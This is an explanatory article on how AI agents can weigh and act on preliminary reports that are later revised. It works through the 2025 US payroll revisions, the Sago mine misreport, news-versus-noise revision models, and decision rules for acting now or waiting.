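# How AI agents should act on preliminary information that is often corrected later

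## What preliminary information is and why it gets corrected

Preliminary information is an account of an event or quantity that someone publishes before better information exists. Examples include casualty counts in the first hours after an earthquake and the first official estimates of employment. Publishers often correct these accounts later, sometimes on a fixed schedule and sometimes only when someone notices a mistake. Readers have to decide how much to believe them and whether to act before the correction comes. Those readers now include AI agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that take actions as well as answer questions.

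### One figure and its revisions

The official estimate of US job growth in May 2025 has changed three times and will probably change again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that surveys employers every month, published the first three figures below between June and August 2025. The fourth comes from the BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), which included that year's annual revision.

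| Published | Jobs added in May 2025 | Change from the previous figure | What the bureau had added |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 139,000 | – | – |
| 3 July 2025 | 144,000 | +5,000 | Late replies, new seasonal factors |
| 1 August 2025 | 19,000 | −125,000 | More late replies, new seasonal factors |
| 11 February 2026 | 13,000 | −6,000 | New seasonal factors, new forecasts of business openings and closings |
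| February 2027 (due) | not yet known | not yet known | A near-complete count of jobs in March 2026 |

In July 2025 employers seemed to be adding about 145,000 jobs a month. On 1 August the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of June's job growth from 147,000 to 14,000 and called its revisions "larger than normal", according to Axios' *Job market barely budges in July, past revisions signal warning for economy* (2025). President Donald Trump called the revisions a "major mistake", according to Bloomberg Government's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025). The same day, he ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged, without offering evidence, that the figures had been politically manipulated.

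A *first report* is the earliest available account of an event or quantity, and the *first release* is the first official figure for a statistic. A *revision* is a later figure minus an earlier one for the same quantity and period, so the August revision to the May figure was −125,000. A *vintage* is a data series exactly as it stood on a given date. The figure for May 2025 is 13,000 in the bureau's current series but 139,000 in the June 2025 vintage, which is the one needed to judge a decision made in June 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* refers readers to the archives of past vintages kept by the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis.

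### Why the first figure comes out early

The bureau could avoid many of these changes by waiting for the late replies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to jobs numbers* (2013) explains that it doesn't wait because users want the earliest possible reading of the job market and, in the bureau's experience, the first estimate is generally good. It calls that estimate a "quick but lower-resolution snapshot". Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, described the choice as one between timeliness and accuracy: "you can't give both at the same time" (quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Question of Speed vs Accuracy of US Jobs Data Rekindled*, 2025).

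The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) describes the calendar. Each month the bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they had on the payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It collects replies for 10 to 16 days, until the last Friday of the month, and usually publishes the first estimate on the first Friday of the next month. A second estimate follows one month later and a third a month after that. The figure then stands until the following February, when the bureau makes its annual *benchmark revision*, which corrects the survey against a near-complete count from unemployment insurance tax records.

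In 2024, an average of 60.4 per cent of the employers from whom the bureau expected a reply had answered in time for the first estimate, 89 per cent in time for the second, and 90.9 per cent in time for the third. Most of the missing replies therefore arrive within a month, and very few arrive in the month after that. Allowing more time before the first estimate also raises the response rate. The first-estimate rate for September 2025 reached 80.2 per cent, and Treasury & Risk reported that the bureau attributed that autumn's high rates to extended collection.

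The second estimate for May 2025 barely changed from the first, but the third was far lower. That does not fit the pattern those rates suggest, and late replies alone do not explain it.

### Where the errors come from

Late replies matter because the bureau has to estimate employment at the employers that have not answered. It calculates job growth at the employers that reported in both the current and the previous month, and in effect assigns the same growth rate to the rest. Suppose that employers with 60 per cent of the jobs reply on time and report growth of 0.2 per cent. The first estimate is then 0.2 per cent for everyone. If employers with the other 40 per cent later report no growth, the estimate falls to 0.12 per cent. In an economy of 159 million jobs, that is a cut of about 127,000, roughly the size of the cut to May. The revisions can be this large because the bureau is measuring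 a small change in a very large total. The FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), published by the St. Louis Fed, puts the combined cut of 258,000 to May and June at 0.16 per cent of all jobs.

Knowing in advance which employers report late and how they differ would be useful, but BLS researchers found no consistent pattern among private employers by industry, size, location or method of reply, according to the Congressional Research Service. Government employers, however, often report late, and nearly half of the May and June revisions came from them, largely from state and local education.

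Seasonal adjustment is the second source of error. Schools close in summer and shops hire before Christmas, so the raw count swings by much more than the trend. In July 2025 it fell by more than a million while the adjusted figure rose by 73,000. The bureau estimates the usual seasonal swing from past data, removes it, and re-estimates it every month as new data arrive. Most of the revision to May came from this re-estimation. Between the second and third estimates, the raw change for May fell by only 28,000, from 731,000 to 703,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table. The adjusted change fell by 125,000, so about 97,000 of the cut came from new seasonal factors. For June, the raw change fell by 154,000 and the adjusted change by 133,000, because the new seasonal factors offset part of the cut from late replies. Over both months, late replies account for 182,000 of the cut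 and seasonal factors for 76,000, according to the FRED Blog.

The mix of causes also changes from year to year. In *Measuring Payroll Employment*, the Federal Reserve economist Ryan Decker (2026) attributed about two-thirds of the monthly revisions to private payrolls in 2021–2024 to seasonal factors, but less than a tenth of those in 2025.

The survey also has trouble counting jobs at businesses that open or close. A firm that has shut down is unlikely to respond, and a new one cannot enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee. The bureau covers part of this gap with a statistical forecast fitted to about five years of tax records. By Decker's count, the forecast made up more than 70 per cent of the private job gains in the monthly releases in 2025. It has been fairly accurate recently, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it can mislead when the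 economy changes direction quickly.

Even if every surveyed employer replied, the estimate would still have sampling error, because the survey covers only about a quarter of all jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark* give a standard error of about 74,000 jobs for a one-month change, and the bureau treats a change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000. May's first figure was just above that threshold, but its third was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

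The benchmark revision is meant to catch whatever errors remain. In February 2026 it lowered the estimated number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had named two likely reasons in its preliminary estimate the previous September. Businesses had reported fewer employees to the tax system than to the survey, and businesses that didn't answer the survey had fewer employees on the tax records than those that did. It is unclear why a business would give two different counts. In *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) thinks the most plausible explanation is that some employers included unauthorised immigrants in the survey but left them out of their tax filings. If so, the survey count was the better one. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is also unsure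 that the tax records are correct. The "final" figure is therefore still an estimate, though a better-informed one, and scoring early figures against it is a convention.

The convention is even looser for a single month. The bureau replaces only the March level with the full count and spreads the difference evenly over the previous eleven months, assuming the error built up at a steady rate. No full count will therefore ever replace the survey's figure for May 2025. That figure is adjusted using the March 2026 count, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the March revision at −79,000. Spread over twelve months, that revision would take between 6,000 and 7,000 off May's 13,000, before any further change in the seasonal factors. Berger expects the final revision to be a little higher than the preliminary one, as it usually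 has been.

### Breaking news

News reports of sudden events go wrong for different reasons, and their corrections follow no published schedule. On the night of 3 January 2006, rescuers were searching the Sago coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion had trapped thirteen men. A rescue team's message passed through several people on its way to the surface, and the command centre took it to mean that twelve men were alive. The families heard this within minutes. The state's governor appeared to confirm it, and newspapers across the country put it on their front pages. About three hours later, the families learned that twelve men had died and one had survived.

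The witnesses were honest and close to the event, but they still got it wrong. The governor had no better information than the crowd. The newspapers were all repeating one misheard message, so a reader who saw ten matching front pages had seen ten copies of a single report. Payroll figures are published with collection rates, standard errors and a record of past revisions back to 1979, but the Sago story came with none of these, so readers had to guess its reliability from how such stories usually turn out.

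The later announcement at Sago was a *correction*, a report that replaces an earlier one with a different claim. If the officials had said only that they could no longer vouch for the news of twelve survivors, that would have been a *retraction*, which withdraws a report without replacing it. Because a retraction gives the reader no new claim to believe, the reader has to work out what was reasonable to believe before the report and drop any other beliefs based on that report.

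### Other ways for a report to be unreliable

A preliminary report is an honest attempt to make a definite claim from incomplete evidence. Reports that mislead for other reasons need different remedies.

Some reports are deliberately false. If someone circulates an invented payroll figure an hour before the official release, the record of past BLS revisions can't show how reliable it is, so an agent needs to check where the figure came from. In August 2025, Trump in effect accused the BLS of inventing its figures, but the visible causes of the revision were late replies and seasonal factors.

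Information can also be out of date. The unemployment rate for May 2025 may be accurate for that month but a poor guide to December 2026, because the job market has changed since. A preliminary figure, by contrast, gets revised even though the thing it describes has not changed. May 2025 was already over when the bureau first reported on it. A figure can also be both preliminary and out of date, as when someone today quotes 144,000, which the bureau has since replaced.

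A report such as "hiring held up in the spring" is too vague for a later figure to contradict. An agent with only this report needs a more exact source, and waiting for a revision would not help.

### Why an agent's position differs from a reader's

Most people who read the jobs report in June 2025 did not act on it that morning. An agent with access to a trading account or a purchasing system can act within seconds of publication, before a second source exists or any person has looked at the report.

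This is worse because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and many companies can build on the same model. When people misjudge a report, they err in at least somewhat different directions and their errors partly cancel out, but copies of one model that read the same feed are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

An agent may also save "May payrolls: +139,000" in its notes, pass the number to another agent, or put it in a document that a third system retrieves months later. The bureau revised its figure on 1 August, but the saved copy won't change unless someone has built in a step to check for revisions. Recording which release the number came from makes that check possible.

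An agent's designers therefore face three questions. How much should the agent trust a first report? Should it act on the report at once, or accept a delay to get better information? When a correction comes, what should it do about its beliefs, its records and the actions it has already taken?

An agent deciding whether to discount a preliminary figure should ask if anyone could predict the direction of its revision from what they know at the first release. Economists call revisions that are partly predictable in this way *noise revisions*, and unpredictable ones *news revisions*. Frequent revision is not in itself a reason to discount. An agent that had learned from May 2025 to mark down any figure that is often revised would have done badly in the autumn of 2026, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its August figure from 133,000 to 186,000 and its September figure from 29,000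 to 60,000.

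## Theory: how far to believe a first report

Suppose the economy adds 100,000 jobs in an average month, and the first figure for the latest month is 200,000. The report's *weight* is the fraction of this 100,000-job difference that a reader adds to the average to estimate the true figure. A weight of 1 means taking the report at face value, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. The right weight depends on both how the publisher made the figure and how large its errors are.

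### A report with random error

The true number is x. Before seeing the report, the reader expects x to be m, with variance Vx (the square of the standard deviation). The report is y = x + e, where e is a random error that is independent of x and has mean zero and variance Ve. The reader must choose the weight k in the new estimate, m + k(y − m).

The error of that estimate is (1 − k)(x − m) − ke. Its two parts are unrelated, so its variance is (1 − k)²Vx + k²Ve. A high k lets in more of the report's error, while a low k keeps more of the uncertainty the reader started with. The variance is smallest at

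k = Vx / (Vx + Ve)

and the variance that remains is (1 − k)Vx.

In the jobs example, suppose the reader's prior has a standard deviation of 100,000 and the report's error has a standard deviation of 50,000. Counting in thousands, Vx is 10,000 and Ve is 2,500, so k = 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. The best estimate is 180,000, with a remaining standard deviation of about 45,000. The reader should therefore expect an accurate later figure to be about 20,000 below the first one, and this is a noise revision because the fall is predictable.

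Engineers use the same formula, called the Kalman filter, to track moving objects with imprecise sensors. QuantEcon's *A First Look at the Kalman Filter* derives it for a missile and points out that the weight is a regression coefficient, the slope from regressing the hidden quantity on the difference between the report and its forecast. An agent can therefore estimate k by regressing past revisions on past first figures and adding one to the slope. In the example, the slope would be −0.2, so each extra 1,000 jobs in a first figure predicts a revision 200 lower, and k is 0.8. The agent doesn't need to know Vx and Ve separately.

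### A report that is already a best estimate

Now suppose that the publisher has made the best use of everything known at the time. Then x = y + v, where v comes from information that nobody had yet and averages zero whatever y was. The best estimate is the reported 200,000, with a weight of 1. This holds whether v is typically 5,000 jobs or 500,000.

*News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes two extremes of data revision. If statisticians only piece together incomplete source data, revisions behave like measurement error. If they also use what they know about how the series usually move, through formal methods or expert judgement, revisions behave like the errors of an efficient forecast. *Two Models of Measurements and the Investment Accelerator* (Sargent, 1989) models the same contrast with two statistical agencies, one that publishes its error-ridden data as collected and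 one that filters the data first.

A reader who mistakes the filtering agency for the other one can discount a report twice. Suppose the filtering agency collects a raw figure of 200,000, applies the weight of 0.8 and publishes 180,000. A reader who has heard that job counts are noisy applies 0.8 again and gets 164,000. This is *over-discounting*, giving a report less weight than its record justifies.

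A first report can deserve a weight of 1 and still be imprecise. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US gross national product were largely unpredictable, so when the preliminary estimate was zero growth, zero was also the best single guess for the final figure. But they calculated that one could be only 80 per cent confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 per cent a year.

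In the jobs example, suppose v has a standard deviation of 50,000. The 95 per cent range then runs from about 102,000 to 298,000 for the efficient report, and from about 92,000 to 268,000 for the noisy one. Each range would contain the truth 95 times in 100. The weight determines the centre of the range, and whatever remains unpredictable determines its width. An agent that lowers an efficient figure to 180,000 out of caution moves the range without widening it, and makes its estimate less accurate.

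Taking the noisy report at face value raises the typical error from about 45,000 to 50,000, and discounting the efficient report by a fifth raises it from 50,000 to about 53,000. These increases are small because both reports are fairly accurate. If the noisy report's error had a standard deviation of 100,000, taking it at face value would give a typical error of 100,000, compared with 71,000 for the best estimate.

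A revision is unpredictable only relative to a particular body of information. An agency may use its own data perfectly, while an AI agent also has a business survey that the agency ignores. If the survey helps predict the revision, the agent should adjust its estimate away from the published figure and be as ready to adjust it up as down.

### Mixtures of news and noise

Many figures contain both news and noise errors. *Modeling data revisions* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2011) models each release of a figure for a given period as the sum of the truth, a news error and a noise error. *Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to two competing estimates of the same quantity.

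The noise errors are unrelated to the truth and, in the basic version, to one another. The news errors are cumulative. If part of the truth consists of pieces of information that reach the agency one at a time, the news error in the first release is minus the sum of the pieces still missing. By the second release one of those pieces has arrived, so the error is minus the sum of the rest. News errors therefore overlap from one release to the next and shrink as the figure matures. They are related to the truth but not to anything the agency has already published.

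Another equation describes how the true value changes from period to period. The model can also allow for errors that carry over from one month to the next, and it does not assume that the last release is true.

The Bank of England paper *A state space approach to extracting the signal from uncertain data* (Cunningham, Eklund and colleagues, 2007) summarises the mixture in one number, the proportion of the error that is news. The table below applies the paper's formulas to the jobs example. In every row, the first figure is 200,000 with a typical error of 50,000, and the true figure has a standard deviation of 100,000.

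| Proportion of news | Standard deviation of first figures | Weight | Best estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112,000 | 0.8 | 180,000 | 45,000 |
| Half | 100,000 | 0.875 | 187,500 | 48,000 |
| All | 87,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 50,000 |

The typical revision is 50,000 in all three rows, so an agent can't tell from that number alone which row it is in. But noise makes the first figures more variable than the true ones, while news makes them less variable, because an efficient forecast leaves out what nobody could foresee. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a model that treats every error as noise will give uncertain data too little weight.

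Separating the two errors takes several releases of the same figure. Jacobs and colleagues studied the two official measures of US output, one built from spending and the other from incomes. With a single release of each, their model has six unknowns and only five statistics to estimate them from, while a second release of each brings the totals to ten unknowns and fourteen statistics. An agent whose database overwrites each figure with the next release loses the evidence it needs to decide how much weight to give a first report.

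### Known bias and the range of later figures

If first figures have run too high by 15,000 jobs on average, the agent should first subtract that amount. The 200,000 becomes 185,000, and with a weight of 0.8 the estimate is 168,000. If the figure is efficient apart from its bias, the estimate is 185,000. Cunningham and colleagues allow the bias to shrink as a figure matures. They also show why an average revision needs testing before anyone relies on it. First estimates of quarterly growth in UK investment later rose by 0.49 percentage points on average, but individual revisions varied so much that chance could easily have produced that average. Cunningham and colleagues therefore left bias out of their model.

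Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, combines bias and weight in a single equation. The revision equals a constant for the calendar month, plus a slope times the first release, plus a random remainder. A constant of 20,000 and a slope of −0.2 give the same estimate of 180,000 for the noisy jobs report. The constant and slope are both zero when revisions are pure news, and only the constant is nonzero when the first release has a simple bias.

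The output is a full set of probabilities for the later figure, which is more useful to an agent than a single corrected number. Suppose the agent should make a purchase only if job growth was above 150,000. The probability of that is about 75 per cent given the noisy report and 84 per cent given the efficient one. If the purchase requires 80 per cent confidence, the agent should buy after the efficient report but not after the noisy one, even though both gave the same number.

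Kuang's method also works before the first release, when an agent has only a forecast. It predicts the revision that would follow each first figure the forecast makes plausible, then averages over the results. The forecast error and the revision may reinforce each other. In one of Kuang's examples, changing only the relation between these two errors, and not their sizes, doubles the variance of the later figure.

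For June 2025, the forecast pointed to slowing inflation in core PCE, a US index of consumer prices that leaves out food and energy. The probability of a slowdown was about 98 per cent if the two errors were independent, and at least about 92 per cent however they were related. The later release showed that inflation had risen slightly. One miss is weak evidence against a probability of that size, but an agent that required 95 per cent under every possible relation would not have declared a slowdown. For core consumer prices, an agent following this stricter rule would also have missed six of the eleven correct declarations it could have made by assuming independence.

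### Reports in words

The same reasoning applies to a report that a port has closed, even though it has no standard deviation. The *likelihood ratio* takes the place of the weight. It is how often the source reports a closure when the port has closed, divided by how often it reports one when the port has not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a storm is approaching a port that closes in one storm out of five, so the prior odds of closure are 1 to 4. A trade newsletter has reported a closure in 80 per cent of the storms that closed the port and in 10 per cent of those that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the newsletter reports a closure this time, the odds become 8 to 4, and the probability that the port has closed rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

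A source's track record is usually given as the percentage of its reports that proved correct, which depends on both the source's reliability and how common the event is. With equally careful staff, this newsletter would be right in 67 per cent of its closure reports where one storm in five closes the port, and in 89 per cent where one in two does. An agent that uses the 89 per cent figure where closures are rarer will believe the newsletter too readily. The ratio transfers better between places, as long as the source's error rates stay the same.

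Some sources publish a probability instead of a claim. Suppose a harbour forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance, and events given that chance have happened 70 per cent of the time. The forecaster has already combined the evidence with the base rate, so an agent with no further information should use 70 per cent. Combining that figure with the base rate would count the base rate twice, as the reader did who turned 180,000 into 164,000.

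### Ten copies of one report

Nine other outlets now report that the port has closed. All of them rely on the newsletter, which spoke to one dock worker. Once the newsletter ran the story, the other outlets would have repeated it whether or not the port had closed. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a closure stays at 67 per cent.

An agent that treats the outlets as independent multiplies the odds by 8 with each report. After two reports it is 94 per cent sure. After ten its odds are more than 250 million to one, even though all ten reports rest on one dock worker's word. The newspapers that carried the Sago story gave readers the same false confirmation.

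A copied report adds some evidence if the outlet checks it before publishing. Suppose one outlet phones the harbour office first, and that such calls stop three in ten false reports and no true ones. Its decision to publish then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, which raises the probability that the report is true from 67 to 74 per cent. A second witness would raise it much more. An agent should therefore trace each report to its origin and find out what each outlet added.

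When several sources report a number, the best estimate depends on how much of their error is shared. If ten sources each report 200,000 jobs with independent errors of the size used above, the best estimate is about 198,000, with a standard deviation of 16,000. If all ten copied one figure, the estimate stays at 180,000, with a standard deviation of 45,000. Even partial overlap can greatly reduce the benefit of extra sources. If the ten share 80 per cent of their error variance, the estimate rises only to 183,000 and the standard deviation falls only to 41,000.

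Successive releases of one statistic overlap in the same way, since the third payroll estimate includes the replies used for the first. Cunningham and colleagues show that if an agency never discards useful information and each addition is independent of the last, the best estimate gives no weight to earlier releases once a newer one is out. Averaging the first three figures for May 2025 (139,000, 144,000 and 19,000) gives about 101,000, but this treats the two superseded figures as additional evidence. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a thought experiment, because real revisions are often partly predictable, and earlier releases may then help to predict the next one. Even then, the older figures are useful as a record of how the estimate is moving, not as independent evidence.

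### When the assumptions fail

The weight formula assumes that the prior is known, and this matters most when the economy changes direction. Suppose the first figure is −300,000. With the prior used so far, the estimate is −220,000. But if a recession has begun, a standard deviation of 100,000 around the old average is far too small. With a standard deviation of 300,000, the weight rises to 0.97 and the estimate falls to −289,000. An agent that keeps the old prior will adjust each bad report towards the old average and recognise the downturn late.

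The size of the surprise ought to warn the agent, but the standard formula bases the weight only on the variances because it assumes bell-shaped distributions. A very surprising report deserves less weight than usual if gross mistakes, such as a misheard message or a misplaced decimal point, are more common than the bell curve allows, and more weight if the true value sometimes changes abruptly. A figure of −300,000 could be a mistake or a real change, and the agent can't tell which from the formula alone.

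The size of a report's errors can also change over time. Suppose the standard deviation of the error has doubled to 100,000 and the agent still assumes 50,000. The agent gives the report a weight of 0.8 when 0.5 would be right, so its typical error is about 82,000 instead of the best possible 71,000. The mistake affects its stated confidence more than its accuracy, because it believes its typical error is 45,000, and its 95 per cent ranges contain the truth only about 71 per cent of the time. Dibiasi and Sarferaz (2021), in *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, let the sizes of the news and noise errors vary over time. For US output, the unpredictable part was largest in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the early 2000s and the financial crisis. An agent that had estimated the size of errors from calm years would have been overconfident in those periods.

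Adding older records helps only if the old revisions followed the present pattern. In Kuang's simulations, adding 200 older records to between 50 and 61 recent ones improved the forecasts when both sets followed the same rule. When the older revisions were one percentage point higher, the forecasts were worse than those made from the recent records alone, and ranges meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes contained 83 per cent.

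Even with the right model, the agent has to estimate the weight from limited data. Cunningham and colleagues simulated 25 years of quarterly figures whose first releases contained as much error as signal. When the errors were pure noise, their method cut the typical error of the newest figures by about 30 per cent, close to the 29 per cent that the formula gives when the variances are known. When the errors behaved partly like news, the method cut it by between 10 and 17 per cent. For older figures, the published values were more accurate than the method's estimates. This happened after about ten years with pure noise and about five when the errors were partly news, because so little error remained by then that mistakes in the estimated weight added more error than the method removed.

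These calculations also usually measure errors against the last available release, which, like the payroll benchmark, is only an estimate. Some publishers hardly revise their figures, so small revisions may mean only that they did not go back to correct old errors. An agent that treated small revisions as a sign of accuracy would give the most weight to the sources that correct their figures least.

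## Theory: when to act on a first report and when to wait

Whether an agent should act on a first report depends on how likely the report is to be true, what the agent gains by acting early, what it loses if the report is false, and whether it can undo the action.

### A worked decision

Suppose an agent that buys parts for a factory thinks a reported port closure has a 0.7 probability of being real. If the port has closed, ordering replacement parts now gains the factory $100,000. If it hasn't, the factory loses $200,000 on parts it doesn't need. The harbour office will announce tomorrow whether the port is open, but prices will have risen by then, so ordering after a confirmed closure will gain only $60,000. Another supplier sells the same parts today and accepts cancellations for a $40,000 fee.

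| Choice (thousands of dollars) | If the report is true | If it is false | Expected value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the ordinary order now | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait for confirmation | +60 | 0 | 42 |
| Place the cancellable order now | +100 | −40 | 58 |

The ordinary order has a positive expected value, so an agent that compared it only with doing nothing would place it. But waiting is worth $32,000 more. It avoids a $200,000 loss in 30 per cent of cases, which saves $60,000 on average, and gives up $40,000 in the other 70 per cent, which costs $28,000 on average. This $32,000 is the *value of waiting*, the expected gain from deciding after better information arrives, minus the cost of delay.

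At a probability p, the ordinary order is worth 300p − 200 (in thousands of dollars) and waiting is worth 60p, so the ordinary order is better than waiting only when p is above 200/240, or about 0.83. Between 0.67 and 0.83, the ordinary order would make money on average, but waiting would make more. The cancellable order is worth 140p − 40, which is more than waiting whenever p is above 0.5, so at 0.7 the agent should place the cancellable order immediately.

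The agent believes the report equally in all three rows. If it lowered the probability to 0.45 to be cautious, it would value waiting at 27 and the cancellable order at 23. It would then wait and give up $16,000 on average. The lowered probability would also mislead any other agent that used it for a decision with different stakes. An agent should therefore account for the cost of mistakes when it compares actions, not by changing its probability.

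The cancellable order is worth 58 only if the agent notices the correction and cancels in time. If the agent misses the correction in more than a third of the cases where the report is false, the order is worth less than waiting. The value of waiting depends on whether tomorrow's "confirmation" adds new evidence. If it merely repeats the first report, the agent will always order late and lose $18,000 on average.

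### Where the value of waiting comes from

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for decisions about nature. Clearing a forest can't be undone, so it removes the choice of whether to clear it later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher treated the loss of that choice as a reason against clearing, even for a planner with no dislike of risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who treats uncertain quantities as if they were certain to equal their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

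*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the idea to business investment. A firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For the ordinary order at 0.7, deferring costs $28,000 and the information has an expected value of $60,000, so the agent should wait.

The rule can also produce a slump, because an event with unclear long-run consequences makes waiting more valuable for many firms at once, and they all postpone their projects. Copies of one purchasing agent could create a smaller version of this problem. If thousands of them wait for the same announcement and then order in the same minute, they will push up the price, and each will gain less than the $60,000 it expected.

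According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, waiting is worth considering for most investments because the firm can't get its money back and is able to delay. With the cancellable order, the firm can get most of its money back, so waiting would save only $12,000 in expected cancellation fees and would still cost $28,000. Waiting also has no value if nothing the agent could learn would change its choice.

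The same comparison applies to asking a person for information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents question a user only when the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of the interruption.

### When information improves while options expire

An agent often has several options with different deadlines. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) model such decisions as a series of stages. At the end of each stage, the agent learns something new and at least one option closes for good. They distinguish *expiring* options, which close at the end of the current stage, from *persistent* options, which stay open.

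The rule compares two quantities. The *information gain* is the benefit of choosing among the persistent options after the new information arrives, compared with choosing now and carrying out that choice later whatever the information shows. The *delay cost* is an upper limit on what the agent loses by postponing any one persistent option. If the delay cost is no larger than the information gain, the agent can find a best action for the current stage by considering only the expiring options, which include letting the stage end and seeing what arrives.

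Suppose the supplier's cancellable offer closes tonight, but the ordinary order is still available tomorrow. If the agent had to fix tomorrow's choice today, it would do best to order nothing, worth 0, because placing the ordinary order tomorrow regardless of the announcement would lose 18. Choosing after the announcement is worth 42, so the information gain is 42. Postponing the ordinary order lowers its value from 10 to −18, so the delay cost is 28. Because the gain exceeds the cost, the agent can rule out placing the ordinary order today and compare taking the cancellable offer, worth 58, with letting it lapse, worth 42.

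When the delay cost exceeds the information gain, the agent must also consider any persistent option that is worth more now than the best expiring one. The rule doesn't require an agent to take every expiring option, or to wait whenever an option will stay open. It assumes that expired options cannot reopen, that persistent options will still be usable after the deadline, and that the agent keeps its earlier information. The delay cost has to include lost resources and lost later opportunities because, as Liu and colleagues point out, waiting can have a cost even when there is no fee.

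They tested the rule on software agents that learned by trial and error. In one simulation, an agent restocked a shop from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stopped taking orders on Monday, before an updated demand forecast arrived. The more expensive one took orders until Thursday, and waiting until then changed neither its price nor the delivery date, which was the following Monday for both suppliers. Agents that could order from the more expensive supplier only on Thursday earned more than agents that could order from it on Monday or Thursday.

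Removing options seems to have helped mainly by keeping weaker controllers from making poor choices, since an agent that compares all its options correctly can't gain from having fewer. In a simulation of transfers between five bank accounts, the rule raised the learned controller's average score from −552 to −434, and that of a controller that picked transfers at random from −790 to −720. A planning algorithm scored −330 and made identical transfers with and without the rule, although it gained slightly from the rule in a ten-account version.

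Waiting too readily was also a problem. In one maze, clues gradually narrowed down where treasure lay while rockfalls closed rooms. Agents without the rule ended the first stage early in 70 per cent of episodes, giving up rooms they could still have searched and collecting fewer chests while rewards were highest. Agents with the rule ended it early in about 9 per cent.

In the restocking simulation, Liu and colleagues also added a surcharge for late orders. Above a certain surcharge, the best plan sometimes included an early order from the more expensive supplier, and agents that could still order early outperformed agents that always waited. Always waiting for the update is therefore a useful rule only while the benefit of the update outweighs the loss from the delay.

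### Whether uncertainty is a reason to do less

Other decisions are about how much to do. Suppose an agent's best estimate of demand for a product is 180 units, with a standard deviation of 45, and the penalty is the square of the gap between stock and demand. If the agent orders *a* units, the expected penalty is (180 − *a*)² + 45². The size of the order doesn't affect the second term, so the agent should order 180 units whether the standard deviation is 45 or 5.

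Economists use the term *certainty equivalence* when the best action is the same as it would be if the best estimate were known to be true. Henri Theil proved the result in 1958, and the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* explains it for the case where random shocks add to the outcome. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) gives the usual conditions: squared losses, a linear economy, and a policymaker who knows how that economy works.

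If the agent has already discounted a first report to get the 180, also cutting the order would correct for the same noise twice.

Certainty equivalence fails when mistakes in one direction cost more than mistakes in the other. Suppose costs rise in proportion to the gap between the order and demand, and each missing unit costs three times as much as each leftover one. The agent should then order enough to have a 75 per cent chance of meeting demand, which is about 210 units. Greater uncertainty about demand raises this order. Caution can therefore mean ordering more, as it does here, or holding back, as in the port decision, where a mistake would have been costly and irreversible.

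Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied uncertainty about the effect of the policymaker's own action. Suppose the penalty is again squared, but the supplier is unreliable, so that an order of a is equally likely to bring half or one and a half times that amount. This adds (0.5a)² to the expected penalty, because larger orders now bring larger delivery errors. The best order falls from 180 to 144. The agent accepts an average delivery that is too small in order to avoid very large misses.

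The order would still be 144 if the agent knew demand exactly, so the unreliable supplier is the only reason to order less. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) likewise applies Brainard's argument to uncertainty about the policy instrument but not to uncertainty about the state of the economy. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared Brainard's principle to taking a medicine of unknown potency, where one should "start with a somewhat smaller dose". In that comparison, an employment figure that may be revised creates uncertainty about the patient's condition rather than the medicine's potency.

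Even uncertainty about how the economy works can favour a stronger response. The Banque de France post cites Ulf Söderström, who found that a central bank should act more strongly when it doesn't know how long inflation shocks will last. It also cites Marc Giannoni, who compared policies by their worst outcomes and found that the worst outcome was least bad under strong action.

Svensson and Woodford's *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy* (2002) shows how a policymaker can respond fully to its best estimate and still give little weight to a noisy indicator. In the paper's example, a central bank cares about inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between the economy's actual and potential output. The bank observes inflation exactly but has only a noisy measure of potential output. As the noise grows, the bank reduces that measure's weight towards zero and infers potential output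 from inflation instead, but its response to a given estimate stays the same.

The economist Athanasios Orphanides used US data from the 1970s to argue that policymakers should ignore uncertain output-gap figures and respond only to inflation. Svensson and Woodford argue that this advice can be right for a raw measurement but is wrong for an estimate that already allows for the noise. The same distinction applies to statistical agencies, which may publish raw data or filter them first.

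A noisy indicator also changes the estimate only gradually, so a bank that responds fully to its estimate will still appear to move slowly, which an observer could mistake for deliberate caution.

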